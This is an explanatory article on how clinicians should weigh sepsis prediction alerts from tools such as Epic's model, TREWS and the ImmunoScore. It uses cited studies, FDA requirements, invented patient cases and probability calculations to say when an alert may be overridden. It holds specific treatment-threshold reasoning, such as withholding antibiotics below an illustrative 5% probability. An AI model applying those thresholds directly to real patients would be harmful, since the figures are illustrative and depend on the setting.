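Epic has moved away from dating the onset of sepsis by when a clinician intervened. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company adopted the international consensus definition for the new version of its algorithm. That definition is closer to what clinicians mean by sepsis, but researchers applying it to electronic records still commonly use cultures and antibiotics to identify infection.

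Nobody seems to have measured how often preventive antibiotic courses produce false sepsis labels, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Dutta and colleagues studied 9,704 patients admitted to Mass General Brigham after an operation. They counted 210 with sepsis under Sepsis-3, 199 under the CDC definition and 55 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The CDC definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which should exclude short preventive courses. It gave nearly the same total as Sepsis-3, so short courses probably did not create most of the Sepsis-3 cases, unless the two definitions selected different patients. Longer preventive courses could inflate both totals.

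The software's apparent accuracy in patients who had undergone surgery depended heavily on how the researchers defined sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.84 under Sepsis-3, 0.60 under the CDC definition and 0.91 under the Medicare-based one. A hospital that quotes only one of these figures gives its surgeons little basis for judging how far to trust an alert.

Labels can also make an alert look earlier than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would be early by the label, but four hours later than these clinicians would typically have started treatment. Clinicians who know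 they are reading about sepsis may recognize it sooner than they would on a ward, so seven hours may overstate the gap in ordinary practice.

### What the FDA's limit means on the second day

The FDA's 2024 order on the ImmunoScore also defines the wider class of sepsis software to which TREWS belongs. It states that such a device is "not intended to monitor response to treatment in patients being treated for sepsis", and manufacturers must repeat this limit in the labeling. The FDA has therefore not authorized these products to show whether treatment is working, though the limit doesn't forbid anyone to look at an alert during treatment.

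In the tests of TREWS, physicians reviewed possible cases and dated the onset of sepsis. According to the FDA's 2026 clearance document, a flag counted as correct only if it fell within the 24 hours surrounding that onset. Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. A flag outside the window counted as false even if the patient had sepsis. If a patient was still gravely ill on the second day of treatment and the software flagged them again, the study could well have recorded a false alarm.

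Physicians therefore cannot use the 11.7% to judge how likely it is that treatment is failing on day two. They cannot use the predictive values for Epic's version 2 in the four-system study either, because that study excluded every score from after the patient met the sepsis criteria. No published figure here measures whether a patient known to have sepsis is getting better, which is what the physician now needs to know.

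A new alert on the second day may reflect only the original illness, since creatinine and platelet counts can take days to recover, or it may be the first sign that the patient is deteriorating. The physician can tell which only by comparing the patient's blood pressure, breathing, alertness, urine output, lactate, and oxygen needs with those of the previous day. If all of these are improving, the physician can reasonably decline to restart sepsis treatment from the beginning.

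If a sepsis alert disappears after the second dose of an antibiotic, this does not show that the drug is working, and physicians should not shorten treatment because of it.

### Three patients who have had antibiotics

The patients below are invented, and an alert has appeared for each of them.

Mrs E, 64, received one preventive dose of cefazolin before a planned hip replacement. Four hours after the operation, she has a pulse of 98, a temperature of 37.6°C and a white cell count of 12,800. Her blood pressure is 124/70, she is alert, her breathing is normal and her wound looks clean.

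Her surgeon ordered the cefazolin because it is routine before this operation, so the order is not evidence that anyone suspected infection. The operation can also explain her pulse and white cell count. At Mass General Brigham, 2.2% of patients admitted after surgery had sepsis at some point under Sepsis-3. Applying the alert's overall likelihood ratio of 4.3 would raise that to about 9%, but this is the chance of sepsis at any point in the stay, and the ratio may not hold for surgical patients. A normal examination should bring her chance of having sepsis now well below 5%.

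The physician can defensibly decline cultures, further antibiotics and a fluid bolus, and have a nurse repeat the vital signs in an hour. If the alert came from TREWS within 90 minutes of the operation, the physician would have even less reason to rely on it, because the manufacturer has not validated the device for that period. The antibiotic she has already received would be a bad reason for the override, however, because one dose of cefazolin is meant to prevent wound infections and cannot be relied on to treat pneumonia or an infected urinary catheter.

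Mr F, 71, came in with a fever, a cough and low oxygen, and an X-ray showed pneumonia. Staff drew cultures, measured a lactate of 1.7 and gave ceftriaxone and azithromycin at 10:00. The alert appeared at 10:40. His physician put the chance of sepsis at 70%, and so could not justify an override on the grounds that sepsis was unlikely.

A clinician can justify overriding the alert on the grounds that repeating the treatment would not help. If the right drug is already working, the benefit *B* of a further antibiotic is close to zero and the action threshold is close to 100%, so even a 70% chance of sepsis is below the threshold.

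That argument fails if the first treatment was wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the drugs do not cover the organism, and that adding a suitable drug would then bring the full benefit of 20 times *H*. The expected benefit is 2 times *H*, which lowers the threshold to 33%, and Mr F is well above it. If checks reduce the chance of a mismatch to 1 in 100, the threshold rises to 83% and the override is justified. *On-site blood culture incubation shortens the time to knowledge of positivity* cites earlier data in which the initial antibiotics were inappropriate or unnecessary in up to 40% of cases.

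Mr F's physician therefore needs to check three things before calling the alert redundant:

- *Drug.* It should suit the likely organisms, Mr F's allergies and any resistant bacteria in his earlier cultures.
- *Dose.* A nurse must actually have given it, in an adequate amount, and the next one must be on the schedule. An order alone treats nobody.
- *Source.* Pneumonia should explain the whole picture. Pus around the lung, for example, usually needs drainage as well as antibiotics.

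If all three are in order, the physician can decline new cultures and further antibiotics. Mr F still needs his vital signs checked repeatedly, and his lactate measured if he gets worse. The physician should also record that the alert was redundant because treatment had already started. An entry of "no sepsis" would mislead the next team.

Ms G, who is 58, is getting worse on her second day of ceftriaxone for a kidney infection. Since yesterday, her blood pressure has fallen from 118/70 to 92/54 and her lactate has risen from 1.8 to 3.1. Her temperature is 38.8°C, and she has passed little urine since midnight. Her blood cultures are negative so far, but staff drew them an hour after the first dose.

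Dismissing this alert because Ms G's infection is known and being treated would be indefensible. The bacteria may be resistant to ceftriaxone, a stone may be blocking the infected kidney, or she may have a second infection, perhaps from an intravenous line. Her negative cultures do little to exclude any of these. The problem could also be something other than infection, such as bleeding or a reaction to the drug, but that would need urgent attention too.

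Her physician should treat this as possible shock, with broader antibiotics immediately, fluids, and an urgent kidney scan. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* advise drawing new blood cultures before starting a new antibiotic, even if the patient is already taking one. About 20% of cultures drawn after antibiotics still detect an organism, and a positive result could identify a resistant one. But *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review of the current treatment guideline, cautions that sampling must not meaningfully delay treatment, particularly in septic shock.

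Nobody has shown that these alerts reliably detect treatment failure, so a physician could not conclude from the alert alone that ceftriaxone had failed. Ms G's falling blood pressure and rising lactate justify the change of treatment with or without the alert.

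## Bedside findings that contradict the alert

Ms G's examination supported her alert, but physicians often find a patient who is sitting up, talking normally and asking for lunch. Such findings can justify an override if they lower the chance of sepsis enough. How much they lower it depends largely on whether the software already had the same information.

### What an examination adds

Most sepsis alerts are based on measurements and orders. A clinician at the bedside can also notice things that staff rarely record, or record only in free text:

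- *Appearance.* A patient who is gray, sweating or too breathless to finish a sentence looks ill before anyone takes a measurement.
- *Blood flow to the skin.* Cold hands or mottled knees suggest a failing circulation, sometimes while the blood pressure is still normal. To check, the clinician presses a fingertip for a few seconds and releases it. The color should return within about three seconds.
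- *Mental state compared with usual.* A chart may describe a man as "alert" on a day when his daughter finds him slow and muddled.
- *The patient's account.* Patients can often say when the illness began, how fast it is getting worse and whether they have had shaking chills.
- *An obvious other cause.* A nurse interviewed for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) described a patient whose heart rate reaches 120 on getting out of bed for the first time in two weeks.

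Doctors rely heavily on their impressions of a patient. *Use of sepsis-related diagnostic criteria in primary care* surveyed 206 Dutch general practitioners, of whom 98% said they used gut feeling to recognize sepsis and 38% the SIRS criteria. In *Implementing a sepsis prediction score in out-of-hours primary care*, general practitioners said that rapid worsening, a worried family and frailty made them more suspicious. Both studies show what doctors pay attention to, but not whether it leads to the right diagnosis.

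The same observations can strengthen an alert. If a patient's blood pressure is 118/70 but the knees are mottled, the physician should take the alert more seriously than the recorded numbers alone would justify.

### What an alert adds

Software can combine small changes that no single staff member would find alarming. Suppose a patient's breathing rate rises from 16 to 20 over 24 hours, while the platelet count falls from 240,000 to 165,000 and creatinine rises from 0.8 to 1.1 mg/dL. Each latest value is close to normal, and three different nurses may have counted the breaths. A physician who examines the patient at the end of the day sees only the last point of each trend. One clinician in the 2022 interviews recalled an earlier alert that detected trends too slight for nurses to notice. The hospital seems to have withdrawn it because it fired too often.

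A good examination includes checking how the patient's values have changed since the day before, which the alert may not show. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024), users of version 1 of the Epic model in Chicago reported that it gave no trends and did not clearly explain why it had fired.

An alert may also come before an examination can detect sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients at Michigan triggered an alert more than 15 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At OHSU, a quarter of the warnings gave practically no lead time. A physician who examined one of those Michigan patients right after the alert might have found nothing wrong because the patient was not yet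 septic. A normal examination is good evidence that a patient does not have sepsis now, but weaker evidence that the patient will not develop it in the next 12 hours.

### Physicians' early judgement compared with scores and models

The main comparison is *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024), which studied 2,484 critically ill adults in a Minneapolis emergency department. It excluded trauma patients, transfers from other hospitals and patients with a self-evident diagnosis. An emergency physician rated each patient's likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 within 15 minutes of arrival and again at 60 minutes. The researchers compared these ratings with four scores and with a statistical model they built from the same patients' data. Sepsis was a discharge diagnosis for 275 patients (11%).

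For *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) enrolled 444 emergency patients in Basel who had signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After a short first contact, and before any blood results or scans, the attending physician rated the likelihood of a bacterial infection. Experts who did not know the ratings later decided which patients had a bacterial infection. The table gives the AUROCs from both studies.

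| | Minneapolis: sepsis | Basel: bacterial infection |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's rating | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Statistical model | 0.84 | – |
| SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA | 0.67 each | – |
| General early-warning score | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| C-reactive protein | – | 0.76 |
| White cell count | – | 0.73 |
| Procalcitonin | – | 0.67 |

Physicians clearly did better than the simple scores. This fits the wider record, although such comparisons are rare. SGEM's *More than a feeling* (2024), an emergency medicine podcast write-up, cites a review of one journal's articles from 1998 to 2015. Only 11% of the journal's studies of decision aids compared the aid with physicians' judgement. Physicians did better in 29% of those comparisons, the aid did better in 10%, and results were equal or mixed in 46%.

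The Minneapolis result is less secure than its AUROC suggests. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, accepts the conclusion and says he dislikes decision tools, but he lists serious weaknesses. At 15 minutes, only 7% of patients had enough recorded data for SIRS and 2% for SOFA, which put those scores at a disadvantage. The researchers identified sepsis from discharge codes, and some patients may have developed it after leaving the emergency department. The department also had laboratory results within 15 minutes, which few others can achieve. Asking physicians about sepsis may also have prompted them to consider it.

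Neither study tested a commercial AI alert. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* pooled 98 AI models from 36 studies and found an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for older scores. The models performed about as well as the physicians, but the patients and definitions differed too much to tell which is more accurate. For judging overrides, the most important measure is physicians' accuracy when they disagree with the software, but the two physician studies measured only their accuracy across all patients.

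### What a low rating means

Pandey, Knack and colleagues (2025) analyzed the Minneapolis ratings further in *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis*, treating a rating of 50 or more as a diagnosis of sepsis.

| Rating at 15 minutes | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 227 | 333 |
| Below 50 | 48 | 1,876 |

At a cut-off of 50, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 85%, so a rating below 50 had a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 (0.17 / 0.85). Of the 1,924 patients rated below 50, 2.5% had sepsis. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 96% and specificity 52%, so a rating below 10 had a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. Roughly 1% of patients rated below 10 had sepsis.

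A rating below 50 means only that the physician thought sepsis less likely than not, which is a poor reason to withhold antibiotics when the illustrative threshold is 5%. The Minneapolis physicians seem to have agreed. They initially rated sepsis as unlikely in 48 patients who had it, but 88% of those patients received antibiotics within three hours. When a physician says "I don't think this is sepsis", a colleague could reasonably ask whether that means a 40% probability or a 4% one.

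### Why clinicians say they dismiss alerts

Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses in late 2023. The participants dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or concerned a patient whom staff were already evaluating for sepsis. They also dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient for whom they were not primarily responsible.

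*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of doctors in training at a Pennsylvania hospital. Their alert used fixed criteria, including SIRS, rather than AI, and popped up whenever someone opened the chart of a patient who met them. Only 92 of 673 trainees replied, and people annoyed by an alert may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Of the 92, 67 found the alert or its companion treatment guide unhelpful and chose reasons from a list, so their answers describe complaints about the tools rather than grounds for particular overrides.

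| Reason | Chicago interviews | Pennsylvania survey | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient does not seem septic | Yes | 75% | Probability of sepsis |
| Staff are already evaluating or treating the patient | Yes | 69% | Benefit of doing more |
| Too many alerts | Yes | 67% | Design of the alert |
| Alert interrupts other work | Yes | 51% | Timing of the response |
| Clinician is not on the patient's main team | Yes | – | Who should respond |

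Only the first two reasons can justify declining treatment. An interruption can justify waiting a few minutes or asking a colleague to go instead. A doctor who is not looking after the patient needs to make sure the patient's care team knows about the alert. These dismissals carried an extra risk in Chicago, where users could not reopen a closed alert.

A positive predictive value of 12% already accounts for the alert's frequent false alarms. A physician who starts from 12% and then discounts the alert because "it is usually wrong" has counted them twice. One practitioner in the 2022 interviews admitted to often pressing "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen, so an entry that looks like a clinical judgement in the record may not reflect one.

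Hospitals can misread these entries when they measure whether an alert has improved. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25 to 30% of alerts from COMPOSER, and to 18 to 22% after two emergency departments switched to the version that also uses clinical notes. The abstract treats the fall as a sign of usefulness and acceptance, but some of it may result from the design. In the published version of the system, an uncertain score leads to an alert only if the notes already record a suspected bacterial infection, and a clinician who has just recorded that suspicion is unlikely to answer "no infection suspected".

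Clinicians seem to reach their own view before considering an alert. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024), 12 clinicians reviewed simulated cases with an early-warning score on the screen. None mentioned the score when first analyzing a case, and they based their decisions on the clinical data. This habit protects patients when the score is wrong, but it also means an accurate score may change little.

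### Combining the examination with the alert

The likelihood ratios from the Michigan study show what a reassuring examination can do. The examination's ratio of 0.3 is illustrative.

| Stage | Odds of sepsis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 0.075 | 7% |
| After the alert (× 1.9) | 0.143 | 12.5% |
| After the examination (× 0.3) | 0.043 | 4% |

The patient's 4% probability of sepsis is below the illustrative 5% threshold for antibiotics but above the 1% threshold for re-examination, so the physician can withhold antibiotics but needs to re-examine the patient. Canceling the monitoring would require a much more reassuring finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.07.

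Overriding a more accurate alert requires more reassuring findings. At OHSU, 26% of patients with a version 2 alert had or developed sepsis. The same examination would lower that probability only to 9.5%, so a physician there would need findings about twice as reassuring to get it below 5%. Physicians who learned to discount version 1 alerts should not do the same with version 2.

These sums work only if the examination supplies evidence that the alert did not already contain. The correct calculation is

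odds after both = prior odds × ratio of the alert × ratio of the examination *among patients with an alert*

The last term can differ from the examination's ratio among patients in general. Suppose 24% of all patients with sepsis and 80% of those without it have a reassuring examination, which gives the ratio of 0.3. Most patients without sepsis look well partly because their pulse and breathing are normal. But many patients with false alerts triggered the alert with a fast pulse or fast breathing, so perhaps only 40% of them have a reassuring examination, compared with 20% of patients with true alerts. The ratio among patients with an alert is then 0.5 and the chance of sepsis is 6.7%, which is above the threshold for antibiotics.

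The overlap can also exaggerate the risk if the physician feels the fast pulse that triggered the alert and counts it as further evidence. The same problem arose in Basel, where Espejo and colleagues hid the early-warning score to get a judgement independent of it, but found it practically impossible to hide the vital signs. Because physicians in Minneapolis also knew the vital signs, clinicians cannot multiply the 0.2 from that study by the ratio of an alert based on those signs.

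A patient's warm hands, clear thinking and convincing history add more information than rechecking the monitor, because they are less likely to have influenced the score. A physician who estimates the chance of sepsis at 4% after seeing the alert should keep that estimate, because it probably already takes the alert into account.

### First impressions and the patients they mislead

A critic could object that letting bedside findings override the alert trusts clinicians too much. People tend to anchor, holding on to a first impression when later evidence ought to change it. A physician who decides at first glance that a patient looks well may then explain away a high lactate, and the alert exists partly to prevent that.

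The Minneapolis data support some of this worry. Physicians initially missed sepsis in 48 patients. These patients had less alarming vital signs than those whose sepsis physicians recognized, but their blood tests were at least as abnormal.

| Median | Recognized at 15 minutes | Missed at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 37.7°C | 36.9°C |
| Systolic blood pressure, mm Hg | 115 | 130 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.3 | 3.6 |
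| White cells, per mm³ | 13,100 | 14,600 |

At 60 minutes, physicians still rated 23 of the 48 below 50 but had raised their ratings for the other 25. Pandey and colleagues conclude that prompt abnormal laboratory results can correct a missed diagnosis. Taming the SRU's *Sniffing out Sepsis* gives a sensitivity of 85.1% at 60 minutes, which means that about 41 patients with sepsis had ratings below 50. If physicians rated every patient twice, they must also have lowered about 18 correct first ratings to below 50. A second look therefore seems most useful when it brings new information, such as a lactate result or new vital signs.

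Looking well is least reassuring in patients whose bodies do not produce the usual signs of infection.

Older people may have sepsis without a fever and may only seem weak, confused or "not themselves". In *Longer time to antibiotics and higher mortality among septic patients* (Wallgren, Antonsson and colleagues, 2016), a Swedish study of emergency patients, those with sepsis who arrived with this kind of vague decline waited longer for antibiotics and died more often than other patients with sepsis. By contrast, physicians in Pandey and colleagues' study overdiagnosed sepsis in older patients and did not miss it significantly more often. But staff had already sent those patients to a resuscitation room, so the result is weak evidence about an 85-year-old who looks comfortable on a ward.

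In *immunosuppressed patients*, a weak immune response can produce few symptoms. Clinicians may also be unaware that a patient is immunosuppressed. An emergency physician quoted in Relias Media's *Confusing presentation could result in successful missed sepsis claims* warns that drugs such as adalimumab and infliximab, which patients take for arthritis, psoriasis or bowel disease, are often missing from the medication list or not recognized as a serious risk. Antibiotics are also justified at a lower probability of sepsis in these patients. If treatment helps them twice as much as in the illustrative case, the threshold is 2.4%, so a 4% chance of sepsis no longer justifies withholding antibiotics.

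Beta-blockers, which many people take for high blood pressure or heart disease, limit how fast the heart can beat. A patient taking one may have a pulse of 84 when it would otherwise have reached 110. In these patients, the physician should give a normal pulse little weight and look more closely at breathing, skin, mental state and lactate.

In all these patients, the examination's likelihood ratio is closer to 1. If it is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the chance of sepsis after the Michigan alert is still about 8%, and the same calm appearance no longer supports withholding antibiotics.

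### Three things to state before overriding

A clinician can guard against anchoring by stating three things before declining treatment on the strength of an examination:

1. *The finding that contradicts the alert.* It should be specific, and preferably something the software did not have. "Warm hands, clear-headed, says he feels as usual" qualifies, but "looks fine" does not.
2. *The diagnosis that explains the alert.* It has to account for the values that triggered the alert and for any other new abnormality.
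3. *The time of the next look.* The clinician also decides in advance what result would change the decision.

None of the studies above tested this rule, but each part addresses a known weakness. Naming a finding distinguishes clinical judgement from irritation with the alert. When clinicians also name a diagnosis, they can see any values it does not explain. Checking the patient again later matters because some alerts precede any visible illness and because half of the early misses in Minneapolis were discovered within the hour.

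Clinicians can be confident in a diagnosis and still be wrong. *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis*, a systematic review, includes a study in which clinicians had misidentified the site of infection in 113 of 974 patients. Of these patients, 24.8% died in hospital, compared with 13.7% of the others. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, though infections that are hard to locate may also be harder to cure. The clinician's diagnosis should therefore stay provisional until the patient is reassessed.

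Suppose Mr H, who is 58 and has been in bed for two weeks with a broken pelvis, walks to the door with a physical therapist, and an alert fires on a pulse of 120 and a breathing rate of 24. Ten minutes later he is comfortable, his hands are warm and his pulse is 88. His rapid recovery contradicts the alert, and exertion after long bed rest explains both triggering values. His overnight results show no worrying trend. His physician can decline cultures and antibiotics and ask the nurse to repeat the vital signs in an hour. If his pulse had stayed at 120, exertion would no longer have explained it, and the physician would have had to reconsider infection and also consider a blood clot in the lung, which is a danger after two weeks in bed.

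Relias Media's *Certain Patients Might Meet Criteria, Still Do Not Receive Formal Sepsis Diagnosis* describes a harder case. A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, takes a blood thinner and arrives confused. The patient's heart and breathing rates meet the SIRS criteria but are always high. A clotting test result is high enough to count as organ dysfunction, but the blood thinner has raised it. The article may be right that this patient meets the official criteria without having sepsis.

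On arrival, though, an override would fail the second requirement. The heart rhythm and the blood thinner explain everything except the confusion, the only thing that has changed. The confusion could come from an infection or bleeding in the brain, which blood thinners make more likely. The patient needs an urgent brain scan and a search for infection, and the physician cannot yet use the long-standing abnormalities as a reason to decline either.

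## Patients unlike those the system was tested on

The patient with atrial fibrillation had a pulse that looked abnormal but was usual for that patient. Whole groups, such as pregnant women and young children, have normal values that differ from those of most adults in hospital. Manufacturers have often not tested their software on these groups, so nobody knows how accurate the alerts are for them. That uncertainty alone does not justify ignoring an alert, because the patient may still have the low blood pressure or fast breathing that triggered it.

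### Three ways a ward can differ from the validation cohort

A validation cohort is the group of patients on whom researchers tested a finished model. The results may not hold on a ward where sepsis is more or less common, where patients have different normal values or illnesses, or where staff define sepsis or record data differently. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools, attributes the tools' inconsistent performance to differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality.

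*A different rate of sepsis* changes how likely a patient with an alert is to have sepsis, even if the software works as before. The table uses the sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% from the Michigan study, and assumes that 2% of patients on one ward and 20% on another have sepsis. The last column also accounts for a reassuring examination, using the illustrative likelihood ratio of 0.3.

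| Patients with sepsis | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Chance of sepsis with an alert | Chance without an alert | Chance with an alert and a reassuring examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 66 | 136 | 33% | 17% | 13% |

After the same alert, the same examination lowers a patient's probability of sepsis to far below the illustrative 5% threshold for antibiotics on the first ward but leaves it well above the threshold on the second. Even without an alert, a patient on the second ward is more likely to have sepsis than a patient with an alert on the first.

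Sensitivity and specificity usually change when the patients do. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 1.8% of MetroHealth's patients had sepsis. With the specificity measured at Michigan, an alert at MetroHealth would have meant about a 6% chance of sepsis, but the actual figure was 20% because specificity at MetroHealth was 96%. One likely reason for the higher specificity is that half of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis left within about five hours, compared with 17 hours at Michigan. Software can distinguish sepsis from a minor complaint more easily than from another serious illness.

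*Different normal values* can make a healthy person look ill, as in pregnancy. The values below are approximate textbook figures, and references differ slightly.

| | Usual adult value | Late pregnancy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, per minute | 60–100 | 10–20 higher | Can exceed the SIRS limit of 90 |
| White cells, per mm³ | 4,000–11,000 | Up to about 16,000, higher in labor | Can exceed the SIRS limit of 12,000 |
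| Carbon dioxide in arterial blood, mm Hg | 35–45 | About 30 | Below the SIRS limit of 32 |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | 0.6–1.1 | 0.4–0.8 | Can hide kidney injury |

A healthy woman near the end of pregnancy can meet three SIRS criteria. Blood pressure also falls slightly in mid-pregnancy. As in sickle cell disease, a low usual creatinine can hide kidney injury, because her level can double from 0.5 to 1.0 without adding any SOFA points. Her breathing rate should hardly change, because she breathes more deeply, not faster, so a rate of 26 needs an explanation just as it would in any other patient.

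Pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that causes high blood pressure, can lower the platelet count and damage the liver and kidneys, which adds SOFA points without any infection. COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar data may not flag these patients, since each of these values is common in other adults.

The same patient can get a different score at a hospital that records vital signs more often. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024) that the ImmunoScore uses the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure from the previous six hours. Suppose a patient breathes steadily at 18 breaths a minute, and nurses' counts vary around that with a standard deviation of 2. The breathing rate used in the score averages 18 if nurses count once in those six hours, but about 20.5 if they count every hour, which makes the patient look sicker.

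The ImmunoScore's developers left out treatments and subjective judgements because these depend on local protocols. TREWS uses treatments and orders, so a change in local ordering habits could affect it more than the ImmunoScore.

Changing the criteria for labeling patients septic changes a system's measured accuracy even when its scores stay the same, as happened with surgical patients at Mass General Brigham. Before a hospital compares its results with a manufacturer's, it must check that both used the same criteria.

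### Groups outside the FDA's evidence

The manufacturers of TREWS and the ImmunoScore have not tested them in several groups of hospital patients. The table lists the limits from the FDA's 2026 clearance document for TREWS and from the ImmunoScore decision summary that Innolitics reproduces. A dash marks a group that the ImmunoScore's published limits do not mention.

| Group | TREWS | ImmunoScore |
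|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Not validated | Not evaluated |
| Labor and maternity units | Not validated | Not validated in labor and delivery units |
| Intensive care | Part of the validation study | Not validated |
| Surgery in the past 90 minutes | Not validated | – |
| Trauma, not yet stabilized | Not validated | – |

Some of these gaps do not restrict where a hospital may use the software. The FDA cleared TREWS for adults throughout their stay in acute care, so a 30-year-old on a maternity ward falls within the cleared use even though nobody validated the device there. The software may well flag her unless the hospital has turned it off on that ward.

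The limits for pregnancy are also based on hospital unit rather than on pregnancy itself. A woman who comes to the emergency department with a cough at 30 weeks pregnant is not in a maternity unit, but she has the same fast pulse and high white cell count as the women who are. Her physician should interpret an alert with the same caution in either place. Neither validation study's published description says how many patients were pregnant.

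Untested patients also differ in how closely they resemble the tested population. A healthy 17-year-old has nearly the same normal values as an 18-year-old. An infant can have a normal resting pulse of 140, which would be alarming in an adult. The 17-year-old and the infant are both below the tested age range, but a clinician has much more reason to distrust an adult model's score for the infant.

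### The two validation cohorts

The TREWS cohort was about ten times as large, but the ImmunoScore study gives much more detail about its patients.

| | TREWS | ImmunoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7,732 hospital encounters (7,298 patients) | 698 patients |
| Sites | Four US hospitals at three clinical sites | Boston (356), Royal Oak, Michigan (277), and a veterans' hospital in Chicago (65) |
| Patients included | Consecutive adults | Adults with a blood culture order |
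| Sepsis | 233 (3%) | 151 (22%) |
| Race | No figures published | White 58%, Black 22%, Asian 2%, unknown 17% |
| Other illnesses | No figures published | Kidney disease 31%, weakened immunity 27%, chronic lung disease 24%, heart failure 24% |
| Main result | Sensitivity 79.4%, specificity 89.5% | AUROC 0.81 |

The manufacturer of TREWS set out to show, with 95% confidence, that the system's sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 80%. Specificity met the target, but sensitivity did not, because its confidence interval ran from 74.2 to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device based on its results as a whole, including the accuracy of individual flags.

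TREWS flagged 185 septic encounters within the 24 hours surrounding onset and 784 encounters without sepsis, so roughly one in five of these flagged patients had sepsis. Its likelihood ratio was 7.6 (0.794 / 0.105), about four times that of version 1 of the Epic model at Michigan. A physician who has learned to distrust the older Epic alert should be slower to dismiss a TREWS alert in a patient like those in the study.

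The manufacturer found no statistically significant differences by race, ethnicity, age or gender, but the study could easily have missed a substantial one. If a racial group accounted for 15% of the septic encounters, for example, it would have only 35 of them, and a measured sensitivity of 79% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

The ImmunoScore is another example of how much the rate of sepsis affects what a result means. In the external validation cohort, 3% of patients in the low category had sepsis, 13% in the medium, 37% in the high and 70% in the very high. These figures apply to patients who had a blood culture ordered because a clinician already suspected infection. The high category has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, so if a hospital ran the test on everyone in an emergency department where 3% have sepsis, a patient with a "high" result would have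 about a 6% chance of sepsis, rather than 37%, assuming the ratio held.

Seven patients with sepsis received a low score. None died in hospital, compared with 12.8% of all patients with sepsis. The decision summary presents this as evidence that missed patients tend to be less ill. That may be true, but no deaths among seven patients is compatible with a true death rate as high as about 35%.

Some features of the study differed from ordinary use, and the manufacturer tested two of them:

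- *Frozen blood.* Hospitals did not routinely measure procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, so the manufacturer measured both in frozen samples. When it substituted fresh procalcitonin results for 106 patients, only three changed risk category.
- *Local judges.* Physicians at each patient's own hospital decided whether the patient had sepsis, which could have built local habits into the label. Physicians from other hospitals reviewed 70 of the cases and agreed on 68.

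Bhargava and colleagues excluded about 7% of potentially eligible patients for lacking the required measurements, and the excluded patients were more often already on a ward or in intensive care. The patients used to build the model were 82% white and 1% Hispanic, although the validation cohort was more varied.

An adult can also belong to a group that the study barely covered. The cohort included 14 Asian patients and six patients with AIDS. If sepsis was as common in these groups as in the whole cohort, about three of the Asian patients and one of the patients with AIDS had it. That is too few cases to measure sensitivity in either group, even though the approved use includes both.

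### What manufacturers must disclose and monitor

The federal regulation for this type of software is 21 CFR 880.6316. The FDA set out the requirements in its 2024 order on the ImmunoScore. Manufacturers must test the software on patients representative of its intended users, keep the test data separate from the training data, and analyze results by study site and relevant demographic group. The labeling must repeat the limit on monitoring treatment, and it must also give:

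- the sources, sites and sizes of the development and validation data, with participants' age, gender, race or ethnicity, and condition
- the validation results, and any groups for whom the software may perform differently
- how the manufacturer determined which patients had sepsis
- the inputs and outputs, and how to interpret them
- the hardware and operating system required
- situations in which the software may not perform as expected
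- a warning against using the output as the sole basis for judging sepsis

After the software goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance in real use, look for the causes of any difference from the validation results, and assess how that difference affects safety and effectiveness. It must also tell users how well the software currently performs. Bayesian Health's plan for TREWS includes corrective action if performance declines.

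These duties fall on manufacturers, but hospitals can use them. A hospital with many Asian patients can ask Prenosis for results in that group, and a maternity unit can ask Bayesian Health whether it has data from such units yet. If the manufacturer has none, the hospital knows it must collect its own.

Some sepsis alerts have no such label. When the FDA authorized the ImmunoScore in 2024, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using early-detection tools the agency had not reviewed. The FDA had clarified in 2022 that it regarded software that gives a risk score for a condition as a medical device. Clinicians who use an unreviewed tool may have to rely on independent studies to learn where it fails.

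### Tests in more hospitals

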